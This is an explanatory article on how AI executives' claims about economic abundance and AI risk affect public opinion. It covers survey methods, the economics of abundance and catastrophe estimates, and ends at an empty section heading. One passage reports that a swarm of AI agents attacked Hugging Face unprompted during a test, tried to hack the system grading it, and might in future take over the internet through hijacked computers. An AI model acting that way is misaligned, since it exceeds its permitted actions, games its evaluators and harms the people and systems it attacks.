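# How AI leaders' public statements on economic abundance and AI risk shape public perception

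## The two kinds of claim and how their effect can be measured

The people who run the leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies make two kinds of public prediction. One is that AI and robots will make goods and services so cheap and plentiful that scarcity, and with it the need to work, will largely end. The other is that the same technology may eliminate many jobs, or escape human control and even cause human extinction. Interviews, blog posts, stock-market filings and news reports spread both predictions well beyond the companies' customers. Pollsters and social scientists can study whether these predictions change what people think about AI, though each of their methods measures something narrower than it may seem to.

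### The speakers and their stakes

The term "AI leaders" covers the founders and senior executives of companies that build or supply advanced AI. Six are especially prominent, and all six have had a commercial interest in how the public and investors see the technology.

Elon Musk runs SpaceX and Tesla. SpaceX owns the AI lab xAI, which had earlier merged with the social network X, so he controls both an AI product and a channel for his statements. He held 85.1% of SpaceX's votes when the company filed to go public, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). He also has an unusually direct financial interest in abundance, because Tesla's 2025 pay plan could bring him stock worth about $1 trillion if the company reaches a market value of $8.5 trillion and meets targets that include a million humanoid robots, as IBTimes UK reported in *Elon Musk Could Gain 56% Voting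 Control in $3.5T SpaceX-Tesla Merger*.

Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude and listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. He and his six co-founders together own about 10% of the company. Reuters calculated that their shares were worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price (*Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*, The Korea Times, 2026).

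Sam Altman, chief executive of ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, is an exception because he took no shares in his own company, a decision he now regrets. His wealth comes largely from other investments, while his co-founder Greg Brockman holds an OpenAI stake worth nearly $30 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?*. Altman still has to persuade investors. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI was seeking around $30 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI shifts value to US$1.25 trillion as funding talks finalise*.

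Mark Zuckerberg founded Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and controls it through shares that carry extra votes. Demis Hassabis heads Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company, Alphabet, so he speaks as a senior employee of a company that sells AI. Jensen Huang co-founded Nvidia, the dominant supplier of AI chips. He resigned as chief executive on 12 November 2026 and is now a former AI leader. Onmanorama's *Nvidia CEO and co-founder Jensen Huang steps down* (2026) put his stake at about 3.61% of a $4 trillion company, or roughly $144 billion.

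These companies compete, but they also finance and supply one another. Google and Nvidia both bought Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside its listing, and Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month. A statement that raises investors' confidence in one company can therefore enrich the owners of another. These ties give listeners a reason to wonder whether the speakers are sincere, though they don't show that any speaker is insincere.

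### Abundance claims and risk claims

Musk's phrase "universal high income" is an example of an abundance claim. He means a future in which everyone has a high material standard of living, whether or not they work. Many optimistic statements about AI promise much less. *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that Altman told an Amazon conference on 1 December 2026 that AI was fuelling a "new renaissance", in which start-ups do in a weekend what would once have felt like years of work. He also spoke of individuals finding new ways to be useful to each other. Altman was claiming that AI brings benefits, but in the future he described, people still work.

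Risk claims cover job loss and existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Altman made a claim about existential risk one day before the Amazon conference. In an essay he signed with Brockman, OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future (summarised in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, 2026).

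The same speaker can make both kinds of claim, so they do not sort speakers into optimists and pessimists. Anthropic made both in the 400-page prospectus for its share sale. According to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*, the company told investors that AI might help cure diseases such as cancer and might also evolve beyond people's ability to understand and control it. This mixing makes the claims' effects harder to measure, because a researcher who wants a clean result tests one passage alone, while a newspaper reader may meet the promise and the warning in the same article.

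### From a statement to a changed opinion

After an AI leader makes a statement, journalists or social media users report it. A member of the public then has to notice the report, understand it, and either believe or discount it. Only after that can the statement change a belief ("AI is dangerous"), a policy preference ("the government should license AI companies") or an action, such as voting for a candidate who promises such licensing.

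The process can break down at the start, because executives do not say everything they think in public. *AI CEOs are scaring America* reports that several AI chief executives privately told Axios they feared a popular movement to ban AI. Reporting can then leave out part of the message. The Free Press Journal's headline accurately said that Altman called for limits on AI development, but the essay also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Someone who read only the headline would have missed that second point, and someone who does not follow technology news may have heard neither.

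Technical statements are even harder to understand. OpenAI proposed to base its limits partly on "perplexity", a measure of how well a model predicts text. Few newspaper readers are likely to know what such a limit would forbid.

Whether listeners believe a statement depends partly on what they think motivates the speaker, and informed observers disagree about those motives. In a discussion reported by Axios, Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, said that AI leaders' warnings are partly fundraising and partly companies "justifying their existence". Paul Keary, who heads the consultancy Teneo, said that some executives see the warnings as an expression of real concern. A listener who shares Dowling's view may dismiss the danger as advertising, but may also conclude that the product must be very powerful and buy shares. Axios also said that describing AI as dangerous implies that only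 a few companies can build it safely, which attracts investors and frightens consumers. The same statement can therefore move two audiences in opposite directions, and averaging their responses would hide the difference.

Even a firm change of belief may not change what people do. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a Centre for the Governance of AI review of opinion research, stresses that what people think about something differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into behaviour. The review also draws on a database of about 1,800 survey questions on AI from 2014 to 2023, in which the vast majority of opinion questions asked what people think. Evidence about beliefs is therefore much more plentiful than evidence about feelings or behaviour.

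The losses at each step multiply. If half of all adults see a report of a statement, half of those understand it, and half of those believe it, then only one adult in eight sees, understands and believes it. This sequence is a simplification, because people also pick up ideas from friends without learning which executive first voiced them, and a claim that doesn't register the first time may register the tenth.

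### What polls and experiments can prove

A single poll estimates how many people hold an opinion at one moment, in answer to one wording. Dreksler and colleagues warn that results depend heavily on the framing of the question, the sample, and the timing. Two polls may disagree simply because their questions differed. A single poll also cannot show where an opinion came from. People who follow AI news differ from other people in many ways before they hear an executive's warning, so comparing respondents who have heard the warning with those who have not does not isolate its effect. Asking respondents what changed their minds is not much better, since people are often poor judges of that.

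Repeated polls that put the same question to comparable samples can show that opinion moved and roughly when, which a single poll cannot. Attributing the movement to a particular speech is harder, because other things happen between polls. In September 2026, for example, Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown of AI development, and Altman said that he too would reduce his company's pace. But WOKV's *Who is Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic?* traced the growth of public concern in those months partly to security incidents that Anthropic had disclosed and to the resignation of one of its researchers. Polls in August and October would have captured the combined effect of the announcements, the incidents and the resignation. A more basic problem, according to Dreksler and colleagues, is that the field had too few high-quality tracking studies.

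A survey experiment tests whether a message causes a change in people's answers. Researchers randomly assign respondents to a treated group, which sees the message, or a control group, which sees nothing or something irrelevant, and then ask everyone the same questions. Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in age, politics, prior worry and everything else. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the message caused the difference.

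This certainty depends on an artificial setting. The experimenter guarantees that respondents see the message, which removes the reporting and noticing steps, and usually no rival message competes with it. A survey experiment therefore shows how a statement can affect people who read it, but not how much it has changed opinion across a country.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical experiment with 1,000 people in each group, the treated group reads a warning about AI and the control group reads about gardening. Afterwards, 40% of the control group and 46% of the treated group call AI a serious threat. The estimated effect of the warning is the difference, 6 percentage points.

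Another random draw of 2,000 people would have given a slightly different figure, so the estimate needs a margin of error. The standard error, which measures the typical size of such chance variation, is

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 1,000 + 0.46 × 0.54 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022,

or 2.2 points. By convention researchers multiply it by 1.96 to get a 95% margin of error, here 4.3 points. The data are thus compatible with a true effect anywhere from about 1.7 to 10.3 points. That range excludes zero, and if the warning had no effect at all, a gap of 6 points or more in either direction would turn up only about 7 times in 1,000 such experiments. The researcher can be fairly confident that the warning did something, and much less confident about how much. With 250 people in each group the margin would double to about 8.7 points, and the same 6-point gap could easily be luck.

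The 6-point figure is also a net change. It could mean that 60 people in every 1,000 became worried and nobody else changed their mind, or that 100 became worried while 40 stopped worrying because they found the warning so overblown. The experiment would give the same result in both cases. Either way, most of the worried people in the treated group would have been worried without the warning.

The effect will probably shrink after the survey. Respondents answered within minutes of reading, while the warning was fresh. Over the next few weeks they forget some of it, hear other people contradict it, and drift back towards the opinions of their friends and party. Some may never have changed their minds and just gave the answer they thought the researcher wanted. Researchers can test whether the effect lasts by questioning the same people again later, but this needs large samples. If everyone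 answers again a month later and the gap is 2 points, the margin of error is still about 4.3 points, so the researcher cannot tell whether the effect has vanished or some of it has lasted.

If a third of the public notices the warning in everyday life, those people react exactly as the treated group did, and nobody else reacts, national opinion moves by 2 points. Two ordinary polls of 1,000 people each, one before the warning and one after, would probably miss that change, because the margin of error on the difference between them is about 4.3 points. Each poll would need about 4,600 respondents just to bring the margin down to 2 points. Polls can therefore show no change even if the effect found in the experiment is real, so a lack of change is weak evidence that a statement had no influence.

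### Framing, source and salience

The warning in the hypothetical experiment had no named author. If the treated group had read it under Amodei's name, the 6 points would combine the influence of the message with that of Amodei himself, and a researcher would need more groups to separate the two.

A framing effect is a change in opinion caused by the aspect of a subject that a message emphasizes. To measure it, researchers keep the speaker constant and vary the emphasis, so that one group reads Amodei on cures for disease and another reads Amodei on lost jobs. A source effect is a change in a message's influence caused by the person it is attributed to. To measure this, researchers keep the words constant and vary the named speaker, for instance between Amodei and a university scientist with no financial stake in AI. The direction of a source effect is hard to predict. A warning from an executive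 who profits from the product might persuade people because it seems to go against his interest, or fail because it sounds like a boast about the product.

Testing the effects of the message and the speaker together takes at least four groups: two messages, each shown under two names. With the same 2,000 respondents, each group has 500 people, and the margin of error for comparing any two groups rises from 4.3 to about 6.1 points. The expense of recruiting more respondents may be one reason few studies test an executive's own words under his own name. Experiments with anonymous or invented texts are still useful, but they can only show how the message affects people, not whether it matters that an AI leader said it.

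The choice of survey question matters as much as the choice of text. "How worried are you about AI?" measures concern. Salience is how important people think an issue is compared with other issues, and pollsters measure it by asking respondents to rank several problems or to name the country's most important one unprompted. Someone can be very worried about AI and still vote based on food prices, so a message can raise concern without raising salience. The movement to ban AI that some executives fear would need both, because worried voters put little pressure on politicians until AI outranks other issues for them.

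## What executives say about abundance, and the economic argument behind it

Executives use the word "abundance" for at least four predictions: that the economy will grow much faster, that prices will fall, that people will no longer need to work, and that people will stop using money. None of these guarantees the next. Rich countries' economies have grown for decades while prices rose, and people could still work full time even if goods were very cheap. Researchers who run an experiment on abundance claims therefore have to specify which of the four they are testing.

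### Who predicts what, and by when

Amodei gave the most specific forecast of growth in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), where he described a "dream scenario" in which poor countries grow by 20% a year during the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives. Half of that growth would come from better economic decisions made with AI's help, and half from the spread of new technology. The fastest-growing East Asian economies grew about 10% a year in the late twentieth century. At 20%, an income of $2,000 a head, roughly the figure for sub-Saharan Africa, would reach about $12,400 in ten years if the population stayed the same. Amodei said the scenario was a goal to work towards and would not happen by default.

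Musk's growth claim is far larger and has no date. In April 2026 he wrote on X that the output of goods and services would be "several orders of magnitude higher" than today's, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk Proposes 'Universal High Income' to Combat Rising AI Unemployment* (2026). An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so three orders of magnitude would make the economy 1,000 times as large. That would take about 38 years at Amodei's 20% a year and about 200 years at 3.5%.

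Altman's argument centres on falling prices. In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021) predicted that the price of many kinds of labour would fall "toward zero" once powerful AI could do the work. The title refers to the trend of computer chips doubling in power for the same price about every two years. He asked readers to imagine the prices of housing, education, food and clothing halving every two years, which would bring a $400,000 house down to $12,500 in a decade. He expected AI to do assembly-line work within ten years and almost everything else in the decades after that. In his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", he also predicted that robots would take over the building of AI infrastructure and so make AI much cheaper in the 2030s (Jackson, 2025, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's Superintelligence Predictions Include 'Whole Classes of Jobs' Will Disappear*).

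The prediction that people will no longer need to work comes mainly from Elon Musk. He spoke of "universal high income" in a 2023 conversation with Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, according to Gulf News' *Elon Musk: AI could usher in an 'age of abundance' for everyone*. At a Paris technology conference in May 2024, he said that "in a benign scenario, probably none of us will have a job", and he put the chance of that scenario at 80% (Fox Business' *Musk predicts AI will create 'universal high income'*). In November 2025, he told an investment forum in Washington that work would be optional in 10 to 20 years, and he compared having a job then to growing vegetables in the garden instead of buying them, Fortune reported.

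Musk has not been consistent about whether work will become optional. At the White House on 29 September 2026, he again promised an "age of abundance", with better medical care for everyone than he gets. Stanciuc (2026), in *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare than Elon Musk gets*, reported that a journalist called out, "Not if they haven't got a job." Musk replied that jobs have always changed, and pointed to the office workers who once calculated bank interest by hand. But computers replaced that job without making work optional, so his example suggests that people will find new work.

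Altman disagrees with Musk about work. In July 2026 he said that technology had never delivered the promised leisure and that he did not expect AI to change that (Tangermann, 2026, *Sam Altman Says Even the Power of AI Will Never Lead to...*). In an October interview with Stanford's business school he predicted substantial short-term disruption but no "job apocalypse" (Mint, *Sam Altman's 'chronic disappointment' with MBA students*), and people were still working in the "new renaissance" he described on 1 December. Amodei's position lies between Musk's and Altman's. He expects people to stay economically useful for some time after powerful AI arrives, but thinks that in the long run AI will become so capable and cheap that they no longer will be.

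Musk has also gone furthest in predicting the end of money. In June 2026, as the SpaceX flotation made him the world's first trillionaire, he said that money would "stop being relevant at some point in the future" (Rogelberg (2026), in *Despite his new trillionaire status, Elon Musk says money 'will stop being relevant'*). This fits awkwardly with his prediction of universal high income, because an income is normally paid in money. The two predictions could both hold only if generous payments came first and the end of money later. In November 2026 he still told an investment conference to expect "universal extremely high income", and said that a superintelligence could build anyone a castle as a "side project". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Predicts AI and Humanoid Robots Will Eliminate Scarcity* found no income figure, date or source of funding in the remarks.

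Musk's prediction about money has led him to give financial advice. In January 2026 he told podcast listeners not to worry about saving for retirement in 10 or 20 years, saying it would be irrelevant "if any of the things that we've said are true" (Gulf News' *Elon Musk's bold AI prediction*). On 29 October he dropped that condition and wrote on X that saving for the distant future was "pointless", according to Mint's *Should you stop saving for retirement?*. In Paris he had contrasted the benign scenario with a bad one in which "all bets are off". Savings might be of little use in either scenario. They matter most in a case that Musk leaves out, where AI improves more slowly than he expects and people in their seventies still have to pay rent.

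### From cheap labour to cheap goods

The economic argument for abundance is that machines make production cheaper by replacing human labour, and companies then cut their prices to compete for customers. People can then buy more with the money they have, which economists call a rise in real income.

The argument works well for many manufactured goods, because much of their cost is wages. A carmaker pays its own workers, and the price it pays for steel covers the wages of steelworkers and miners. If machines did all of this work cheaply, the savings would add up along the supply chain.

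Physical work is harder to automate than work done on a screen. Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Fortune that robots remain expensive and specialised, and that progress slows in a technology people have been improving for two centuries. She agrees with Musk that full automation is coming but doubts his timetable. Amodei's essay lists other limits on what intelligence can achieve: cells take time to grow, some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones, and laws and habits change slowly. He compares this to an air force that has run out of planes and gains little by hiring more pilots. He expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, but never around physical laws.

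The best evidence of rapidly falling costs concerns AI itself. Altman wrote in February 2025 that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year (quoted in Willison, 2025). He gave the example of a 150-fold fall in the price per token (the small unit of text that AI companies charge for) between early 2023 and mid-2024. But we can infer little from this about the price of a meal or a flat. If software accounts for 5% of the cost of a meal, free software would make the meal 5% cheaper.

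AI has a minimum cost because it runs on electricity. Altman expects the cost of intelligence to fall close to the cost of power, according to Beebom's *Sam Altman Reveals ChatGPT's Energy Bill and the Road to Superintelligence*. Lower prices also encourage people to use more. In a 2026 Stanford interview that Li Jia (李佳) reported in Chinese, Altman said the shortage of computing power would in some sense last as long as AI kept improving, since one person might run a hundred AI assistants at once. Each task could therefore become very cheap while chips and power stations remained scarce.

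Land is a harder problem, since robots can make very little more of it. Suppose a house costs $400,000, with $150,000 for the plot, $150,000 for building labour and $100,000 for materials. If robots make the labour free and cut the cost of materials by 80%, the house costs $170,000, nearly all of it for land. Buyers who have become richer may then bid up the price of plots. If the plot's price doubles, the house costs $320,000, and most of the saving has gone to the landowner. IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk Predicts Universal High Income and Deflation* reported that one X user made the same point by joking that a basic starter home would cost $400 trillion under universal high income.

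Some goods are valuable because other people cannot have them. When an X user asked Musk who would get the penthouse if everyone were rich, he answered that everyone could have one (NDTV's *Elon Musk Envisions A Future Where "Everyone Can Have A Penthouse"*). Robots could build many more penthouses, but they could not give everyone the best view in Manhattan, because the new towers would block it. People would still compete for the best views, seats at a cup final and admission to famous universities, by whatever means then decided who got them.

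Services raise a different difficulty because customers may want a person to provide them. Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026) argues that people prize human interaction, so human workers will keep some advantage even over machines that are smarter at everything. It cites translation, where AI lowered prices and customers bought more. Some translators left the trade, while others used AI to work faster or moved into legal and medical texts that still needed human checking. Semafor adds that people are good at inventing new things to value. If these writers are right, many people will keep their jobs, but some prices will stay high. A music teacher can teach a limited number of children in a day, and if she could earn more elsewhere in a richer economy, parents would have to pay her more to keep her teaching.

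Of the steps in this argument, executives discuss competition least. A company whose costs fall by 90% has to cut its prices only if a rival would otherwise take its customers. Amodei is fairly confident that rivals will appear, at least in rich countries, and notes that mobile phones began as a luxury and soon became cheap. But many companies can make phones, and if only two or three could supply the best AI and robots, they might keep much of the saving as profit. Altman's plan to tax companies on behalf of everyone else makes most sense if he expects companies to keep a large part of the saving.

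### Who owns the machines

Cheaper goods help only people who have money to spend. If prices halve, a worker earning $50,000 a year can buy twice as much, but if she loses her job to the machines that lowered prices, she needs savings, shares or payments from someone else to buy anything.

Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) notes that in every standard economic model of automation and growth, workers' share of national income falls towards zero when automation goes far enough, and the machines' owners collect nearly everything. Total pay could still rise for a time. If workers receive 60% of an income of 100 and later 10% of an income of 1,000, their total grows from 60 to 100. The owners' total grows from 40 to 900, so they can more easily outbid workers for land and anything else that stays scarce. These models assume that machines can do everything people do, so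 a lasting demand for human services would weaken the conclusion.

American healthcare shows how a country can produce something without supplying it to everyone. Stanciuc compared Musk's promise of superb medical care with figures showing that the United States spent $14,775 per person on health in 2024, almost twice the average in comparable countries. Yet about 26.7 million Americans had no health insurance at any point in 2025. Robot surgeons might make operations much cheaper, but someone would still have to decide who is entitled to them and who pays.

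Altman, Amodei and Musk disagree about who should distribute the gains. In 2021 Altman wrote that most people would end up worse off than they were then if policy did not adapt. He proposed an "American Equity Fund", funded by taxes on companies and land. According to nishio's notes on *Moore's Law for Everything*, the tax would rise gradually and reach 2.5% once the economy had grown by half. A land tax would also recover some of the gain that passes to landowners in the house example. Rogelberg reported that Altman later backed a study of $1,000 payments to low-income Americans, but that by April 2026 he had turned against universal basic income, a regular unconditional payment to everyone, and wanted "collective ownership" instead. People who own shares in the machines have a legal claim on the profits, whereas a government can stop a basic income in its next budget.

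Amodei suspects that a large universal basic income would be only a small part of the solution. He speculates about an economy in which AI systems hand out resources according to values that people have given them, but he does not offer a plan. He also warns that exploitative arrangements are possible and that people will have to fight to prevent them.

In his post of 17 April 2026, Musk called universal high income, paid through federal checks, the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI. Sanjeev Sanyal, an economist and former adviser to India's finance ministry, replied that the policy would bankrupt any government that tried it, eWeek reported. Musk has accepted that who owns the robots and how income is shared are important unsettled questions, according to Esakal's *Elon Musk Prediction*, a Marathi account of his remarks at the All-In Summit. *Musk's fantasy for a future where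 work is optional just got more real* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports Marinescu's worry that people who grow rich from AI may later refuse to pay for those who lost out, even if they support some form of universal income now.

### Would the payments cause inflation?

Musk seems to be describing a way to fund the payments without taxing anyone. "We're basically just issuing money to people," he said in the clip that IBTimes Australia described. He argued that prices would still fall because output would grow faster than the money supply.

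Economists analyse this with an equation:

money × velocity = prices × output.

Money is the amount in circulation, velocity is the number of times an average dollar is spent in a year, prices are the average price level, and output is the quantity of goods and services sold. Both sides measure total spending in a year, so the equation is true by definition. If velocity stays constant, the change in prices depends on how fast money grows compared with output.

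If the government expands the money supply by 20% a year and output also grows by 20%, prices stay flat, because 1.20 / 1.20 = 1. If output grows by 25%, prices fall by 4%. If output grows by only 3.5%, a good rate for a rich country, then 1.20 / 1.035 ≈ 1.16, so prices rise by about 16% a year and more than quadruple in ten years. Musk's arithmetic is therefore correct, and the dispute is about whether output can grow fast enough. The section after next compares his expectations with economists' forecasts.

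The equation also limits how large the payments can be. In an imaginary country with 100 million adults and a money supply of $10 trillion, a 20% increase creates $2 trillion, or $20,000 for each adult, which is closer to a basic income than a high one. To pay each adult $80,000 in new money, the government would have to expand the money supply by 80%, and output would have to grow by 80% that year to keep prices flat.

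The payments would still have a cost even if prices stayed flat. If output grew by 20% and the government created no money, prices would fall by about 17%, and everyone with cash or a fixed pension could buy more. Creating money for the payments would prevent that fall and give the gain to the recipients instead. This may be a good policy, but it redistributes income much as a tax does.

Velocity might not stay constant. If people believed Musk that saving is pointless and began spending their bank balances, money would change hands faster. With money and output both growing by 20%, a 10% rise in velocity would raise prices by 10%. Expected deflation would have the opposite effect, since people hold on to cash when they think it will buy more next year.

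The price level is also only an average. It could stay flat while robot-made clothes became almost free and rents rose sharply, and a family that spent half its income on rent would not experience that as abundance.

Timing may be the greatest difficulty. Musk offers the payments as a remedy for unemployment, so they would have to start when people lost their jobs. Software can replace office workers within a few years, but robots need factories, mines and power stations before they can multiply the supply of goods. If the payments began five years before that extra output arrived, the money supply would grow rapidly for those five years while output grew at its usual rate, and prices would rise by something like the 16% a year in the example.

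## What executives say about extinction and job loss

Musk promises universal high income only in what he calls the "benign" scenario, and he had described a bad scenario years before he used the phrase. In 2026 AI leaders became more specific in their warnings. They cited real incidents, gave deadlines and proposed principles for new laws. Other executives think the danger is overstated or that each company can manage it alone.

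### Early warnings and the 2023 statement

In October 2014 Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that, if he had to guess, humanity's biggest existential threat was "probably" AI. He compared AI's developers to a man in a story who summons a demon, sure he can control it. He also said he was increasingly inclined to favour regulation, perhaps at the international level. The fuller quotation comes from *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, a post by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (Kedmey, 2014) introduced the same guess as a warning "in no uncertain terms".

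According to *Elon Musk predicts jobs will become ‘kinda like a hobby’* (Pringle, 2024), Musk was among the first to sign the non-profit Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments in March 2023. He founded xAI the same year.

Many more executives signed a shorter text two months later. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a ..." The signatories of CAIS's *Statement on AI Risk* include Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, as well as Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and the chief technology officers of OpenAI and Microsoft at the time, Mira Murati and Kevin Scott. Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the start-up Inflection AI, and two of xAI's co-founders also signed. Leaders from Meta had not signed, according to CAIS's *AI Extinction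 Statement Press Release* (2023).

The sentence contains no probability, date or policy. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 50% could sign it, and so could someone who puts it at 1%, because governments spend heavily on preventing unlikely disasters. Signing it also didn't commit anyone to slowing down. Amodei later wrote that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because that year's models were too weak for safety researchers to learn much from them. He compared safety research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

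### Stated probabilities of catastrophe

Musk and Amodei have both estimated the risk from AI. At a conference in March 2024, Musk put the chance that AI would end humanity at about 10 or 20%. Two months later, in Paris, he put the chance of the benign scenario at 80%. Amodei said at a conference in Washington in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Neither man gave a deadline or an explicit condition for any of these estimates, such as whether governments would regulate AI.

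Musk put the chance of AI ending humanity at 10 or 20%, while Amodei gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could also include disasters that most people survive. Amodei's higher figure therefore doesn't show that he thinks extinction is more likely. His January 2026 essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", describes several disasters short of extinction. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he warned of casualties "potentially in the millions or more" and wrote that AI-enabled authoritarianism terrified him. He also named AI companies themselves as a risk, since they control huge data centres and may be able to influence tens or hundreds of millions of users. Amodei has not published a breakdown of his 25%, but if extinction made up only 5 points of it, he would consider extinction less likely than Musk does.

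Because these estimates have no deadlines, two executives who both give a 20% chance of disaster could disagree tenfold about the yearly risk. A 20% chance within ten years is equivalent to about 2.2% a year, while a 20% chance within a century is equivalent to about 0.22% a year.

Conditions can create a disagreement where there is none about the technology. Imagine two executives who both think that catastrophe has a 5% chance if companies slow down and a 40% chance if they race. One expects a slowdown with 50% probability and the other with 80%. Their overall estimates are

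0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 40% = 22.5%

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12%.

The first sounds nearly twice as frightened by AI, though they differ only about what companies will do.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) later rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with "some fixed, random probability of disaster". He thinks the risk depends on how developers train and test their systems and on how societies govern them, and that the right choices can make it very small. This is compatible with his 25% figure if he meant it as a forecast of how well people will choose, but a listener who took it as a property of the technology would have misunderstood him.

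Hassabis avoided numbers in a July 2026 essay, writing that "experts disagree" about the danger. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction, complained that this glossed over a dispute about whether the chance of total catastrophe is about 5% or at least 50%. The blogger Mowshowitz added in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, his commentary on the essay, that a reader could easily conclude Hassabis was worried about jobs.

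### Amodei's unemployment warning

In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. American unemployment was then a little over 4%. The bottom of his range would match the peak after the 2008 financial crisis, and the top would be comparable to rates in the 1930s. Unlike the estimates of catastrophe, the warning has a measurable outcome and a final date, the spring of 2030. But the range only describes how high unemployment could go. Amodei did not say how likely that was, so he would not be proved wrong if unemployment stayed below 10%.

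Longport, an investors' site, reported that Amodei also used the same range for economic growth, predicting a sustained 10 to 20% a year, while repeating his forecast about entry-level jobs. At those rates an economy doubles in roughly four to seven years. A reader who remembers only Amodei's name and the range could therefore associate him with either an economic boom or a slump in employment. He thinks the two could happen together because AI is a universal substitute for labour and is advancing too fast for people to adapt. Workers who lost their jobs to earlier machines could move to tasks that the machines could not do, but AI might learn those tasks too.

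Huang rejected the forecast within weeks, telling reporters in Paris in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. He argued that companies hire more people when they become more productive. This happens when lower prices attract enough new customers that the company needs more staff despite its better machines. The disagreement therefore depends on who does the extra work, because sales can grow without any hiring if AI can do that work as cheaply as it did the original work.

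That same month, Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told employees that he expected AI to shrink the company's corporate workforce over the next few years. Because Jassy can make that forecast come true himself, it has a different kind of credibility from a forecast about the national economy. According to Axios, Alex Karp, who runs the data-analysis and defence company Palantir, told CNBC that AI would reduce the economic and political power of highly educated, often female voters who mostly support the Democrats, while improving the relative position of vocationally trained workers.

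### "We Must Pace the Frontier" and the replies

By the summer of 2026, some AI leaders were asking governments for ways to slow AI down. Hassabis proposed an American standards body that would receive new models 30 days before launch. If the body found major risks, the leading laboratories could coordinate a slowdown, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*.

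Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models' capabilities. He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also cited an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, though nobody had asked them to. Amodei wrote that the agents also tried to hack the system grading their performance, and that some sacrificed themselves for the success of the group.

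The incident did little damage. He worried that a more capable swarm, equally out of control, might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, using a persistent network of hijacked computers. He thought this could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, with the damage rising from there. That falls far short of extinction, but it is a much more concrete claim than a 25% chance of things going badly, since it includes a mechanism, a cost and a date no later than September 2027. The claim is about what AI could do by then, so it would not be disproved if no such attack happened.

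Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators access like that of employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The second would need government help because agreements between competitors to slow down may break competition law. Amodei stressed that limiting the pace did not mean halting training or technical progress.

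Altman and Musk endorsed Amodei's call to slow AI development on the day he made it, according to Murphy's (2026) *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and, alone among these executives, matched Anthropic's commitment by promising that OpenAI would accept evaluators on the same terms. The next day he added that companies did not have to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before acting. Musk's endorsement, quoted in The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* as "Dario is right", did not commit xAI to anything. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, supported independent auditors but also wanted AI's benefits to spread faster. Hassabis called the direction "correct", said the details needed work, and pointed to his own proposal for a standards body, as quoted in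 Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

In his November essay, Amodei called a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. He proposed new laws that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit the overall pace of AI progress and recursive self-improvement in particular. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making future models more capable.

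In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, considered the 14-day wait far too short. He had compared the September proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85. If dangerous AI were six model generations away, as Häggström supposes for the sake of argument, six waits would add up to 84 days. Amodei calls the wait a first small step and an experiment, but he wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and the waits on their own would provide less than a quarter of one year.

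### Executives who see less need to worry

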